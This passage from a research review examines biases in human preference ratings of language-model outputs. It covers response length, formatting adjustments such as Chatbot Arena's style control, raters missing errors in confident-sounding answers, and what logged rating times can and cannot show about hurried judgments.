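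Across all pairs, fewer students preferred the reasoning model's story the longer it was relative to its rival (r = −.34, p = .008). Within each model family, however, the correlation was slightly positive (.19 and .24) and not significant. The overall correlation was negative because of differences between the families. DeepSeek-R1's stories were about 95 words longer than its counterpart's and won less than half of the votes, while GPT-5's were about 41 words shorter than GPT-4o's and won more than half. The stories were all close to 500 words, so the study offers little evidence about large differences in length.

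Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters' quality scores rose with length only until the responses became repetitive.

### Formatting and adjusted rankings

Formatting is harder to isolate than length, because a long response usually has more headings and lists than a short one. Elhassan and colleagues did not include formatting among their surface features. Hosking and colleagues asked raters about formatting errors, by which they meant failures to follow the format or length the prompt had asked for. A response can avoid those errors without looking neat.

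The operators of Chatbot Arena try to remove the influence of formatting from the ranking. Their adjustment, called style control, adds the visible differences between two responses to the Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form, the log-odds that model A beats model B become

a − b + c₁ × (difference in length) + c₂ × (difference in headings) + c₃ × (difference in lists) + c₄ × (difference in bold text)

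As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. The c values, estimated from the same votes, measure how much each kind of difference sways voters. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates how the models would compare if their responses had the same length and format.

Suppose voters choose A over B 60% of the time, a log-odds lead of ln(.60/.40), or about .41. If A uses more headings and lists, and this difference adds an estimated .2 based on votes across the whole site, A's adjusted lead is about .2. Voters would then choose A about 55% of the time if both models formatted their responses alike. On the chess rating scale, A's lead shrinks from about 70 points to about 35.

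This adjustment works only if strength and style don't always go together. If every strong model used headings and no weak model did, we couldn't tell from the votes whether people were choosing strength or headings. The adjustment also doesn't distinguish between voters who liked the look of the headings and voters who found the response easier to use because of them, so A loses credit in either case.

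Correcting for length when training reward models can remove some information about quality along with the length bias. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two such methods, one of which balanced the data by length, weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward models worse at predicting people's choices. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people prefer a longer response.

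Elhassan and colleagues instead adjust their ranking with the accuracy and harmlessness scores. If a clinician preferred one answer but gave the other a higher score for accuracy or harmlessness, the researchers count the vote for the other answer and then refit the Bradley–Terry model. This targets what matters to patients, but it is crude, because a much more accurate answer would lose its vote if its harmlessness score was one point lower. The method also needs a score for each answer, which Chatbot Arena votes don't include.

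Neither correction identifies hurried votes. Suppose half of the voters on a site ignore formatting and the other half, who vote quickly, give it twice the average weight. Style control subtracts the average effect of formatting from every vote, which is too much for the careful voters and too little for the quick ones. The ranking could still be about right if each model got the same mix of voters, but a model that attracted more quick voters would keep some of its advantage from formatting.

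An adjusted ranking can estimate how formatting correlates with votes, but it can't show how many people changed their choice because of it. Researchers could test that by showing the same text with headings to some raters and without headings to others.

### Confident tone

The best evidence on tone comes from an experiment in which Hosking and colleagues varied how sure the responses sounded and counted the errors that raters caught. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively and persuasively, cautiously and uncertainly, in simple language, or in complex language. Baseline responses had no such instruction. The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions and explanations of how to do things.

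One group of paid online workers marked errors in the responses, and a different group scored each response overall from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 responses themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true error rate. They excluded responses that refused to answer.

| Tone the model was told to use | Factual errors according to online workers | Factual errors according to the researchers | Ratio |
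|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of responses | 12.5% | 1.8 |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 4.7 |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 11.2 |

The authoritative responses seem to have contained the most errors, but the workers marked the fewest in them. The workers marked one authoritative response as wrong for every 11 that the researchers considered wrong, compared with more than one for every two among the cautious responses.

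The workers were also more likely to miss that a response misrepresented the user's request, or the text in it, when the response was authoritative. The researchers found this error in 19.3% of authoritative responses and 14.6% of cautious ones, while the workers marked it in 2.6% and 8.5%. The workers therefore trusted confident responses more even when they could find the error by comparing the response with the prompt.

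The exact ratios are less reliable than the pattern. The 300 responses the researchers checked were spread over five kinds of instruction, with at most about 60 for each. Their percentages would be consistent with 6 wrong responses out of 48 for the cautious tone and 14 out of 57 for the authoritative one, so the apparent rise in errors could be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

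Each response got four verdicts, and the researchers kept the most common one, which probably made workers seem to miss errors more often than they did. If each worker had a 20% chance of noticing a given error and the four worked independently, the combined verdict would include the error only about 10% of the time, counting a tie as half. With a 40% chance, the figure would be about 35%. Taking the majority therefore also exaggerates the difference between fairly easy and hard errors to notice.

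The instructions also changed more than the tone. Cautious responses were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, and 24% were refusals, compared with 3.5% of the responses without an instruction. A cleaner experiment would compare two versions of the same response that differ only in whether they include phrases such as "I think" or "this may be wrong".

The raters had no deadline, but they seem to have worked fast anyway. They earned £0.60 for each pair they checked for errors, and since the median pay was more than £13 an hour, a typical pair probably took less than three minutes. In that time, they were supposed to read the prompt and both responses, check for several kinds of error, and look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. For an overall score they earned £0.30 a pair, which implies they spent less than a minute and a half on each. They may therefore have missed some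 errors because they were hurrying. The experiment can't show how many, because the pay was the same for every tone.

Assertiveness ratings from one group of workers also correlated at .68 with quality scores from another. Because different people gave the two ratings, neither could have influenced the other, but confident responses may also have been better in some ways. Factual errors had little effect on overall scores. In the first part of the study, which covered 900 responses, a refusal lowered a response's score the most, while a factual error or a misrepresentation of the request lowered it much less.

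Asking raters to look for errors may help. In the same study, workers who had checked a response for specific errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors than other workers' scores were. But people also find it hard to judge one quality separately from another. Workers marked a response as less factual when the researchers paired it with the wrong prompt, even though the prompt doesn't affect whether the response's facts are true.

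All of these responses came from models released by 2023. The newest models may differ in how sure they sound and how often they are wrong. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, found few comparable measurements of the writing habits of models available in October 2026.

The recent experiments in the review mostly concern other kinds of tone. Cheng and colleagues studied 2,405 participants and found that people who got validating advice about a conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. This is an effect of agreement, and an assistant can agree without sounding confident. Readers don't always prefer a friendlier tone, either. Another study in the review found that in many settings they preferred responses that sounded less human.

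### What logged rating times can show

Many rating tools record how long a person takes over each pair, so it would be easy to check whether quick choices favor longer responses more than slow choices do. The studies of length and tone above don't report this comparison. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the study of story pairs, comes closest. It reports both the time per pair and the link between length and choice, but not how the two are related.

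The students in that study had seven days to finish and took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair to read two stories and answer six questions. Individual students' medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. The fastest student must often have read about 1,000 words in less than two minutes, more than twice most people's reading speed. The researchers kept her judgments because she was a professional reader, her pace was steady, and leaving her out changed the results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the question.

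That last check is weak. Removing any one student moved the reasoning models' share of the votes by at most 4.1 points, but a single student is only one of seven, so removing her can't move the average far. If p is the percentage of pairs in which she preferred the reasoning model, the average of 55.2% moves by

(55.2 − p) / 6

A student who flipped a coin for every pair would have changed the result by less than one point. The check can rule out that one person drove the result, but it can't show whether a fast rater read carefully, guessed or relied on a surface cue.

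For six of the seven students, the overall choice closely followed at least one of their more specific judgments, such as which story was more engaging. This is a better sign that they paid attention, because guessing would not produce that pattern. A surface cue still could, if a student who liked short sentences let that preference decide all six answers. Students did tend to prefer the reasoning model's story when its sentences were shorter than its rival's (r = −.59).

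Data on more raters and pairs would still not prove that hurry makes raters rely on surface features such as length, because pairs differ in difficulty and raters decide easy ones faster. Suppose that 60 of 100 pairs are easy and take a minute each, and that the longer response is better in 45 of them. The other 40 are hard and take four minutes each, and the longer response is better in 20. A rater who always picks the better response chooses the longer one in 75% of her quick decisions and 50% of her slow ones. She appears to rely on length when she hurries, although length never influenced her.

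Raters also differ in care, as they may have in *Interrupting the Chain*. Suppose a careless rater always picks the longer response within a minute, while a careful one reads for five minutes. Quick choices will then follow length more closely than slow ones, even if changing the time limit would not change how either rater uses length.

Reading time can also hide a real effect of hurry. Longer responses take longer to read, so even a hurried rater tends to be slow on a pair with one very long response. If she picks that response, her choice appears in the log as a slow one in favor of length. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because a rater who has already made up her mind may stop reading early.

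Quick judgments are not always worse. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers who compared two AI-written legal documents needed less than half the time of lawyers who scored documents against a detailed list of criteria. Researchers had designed the prompts to produce documents at three levels of quality. Comparisons identified the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for scores. Comparing and scoring are different tasks, though, so the result doesn't show that the lawyers would have compared documents just as well with half the time.

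Researchers can remove some of these confounds if several people judge the same pairs. They could compare each rater's time with her own usual time and with other raters' times on the same pair. That would account for careless raters and easy pairs, but not for a rater who finds a pair easy because she knows the subject. The story study would allow this comparison, since all seven students judged all 60 pairs, but 420 choices between stories of similar length are probably too few to detect anything but a large effect.
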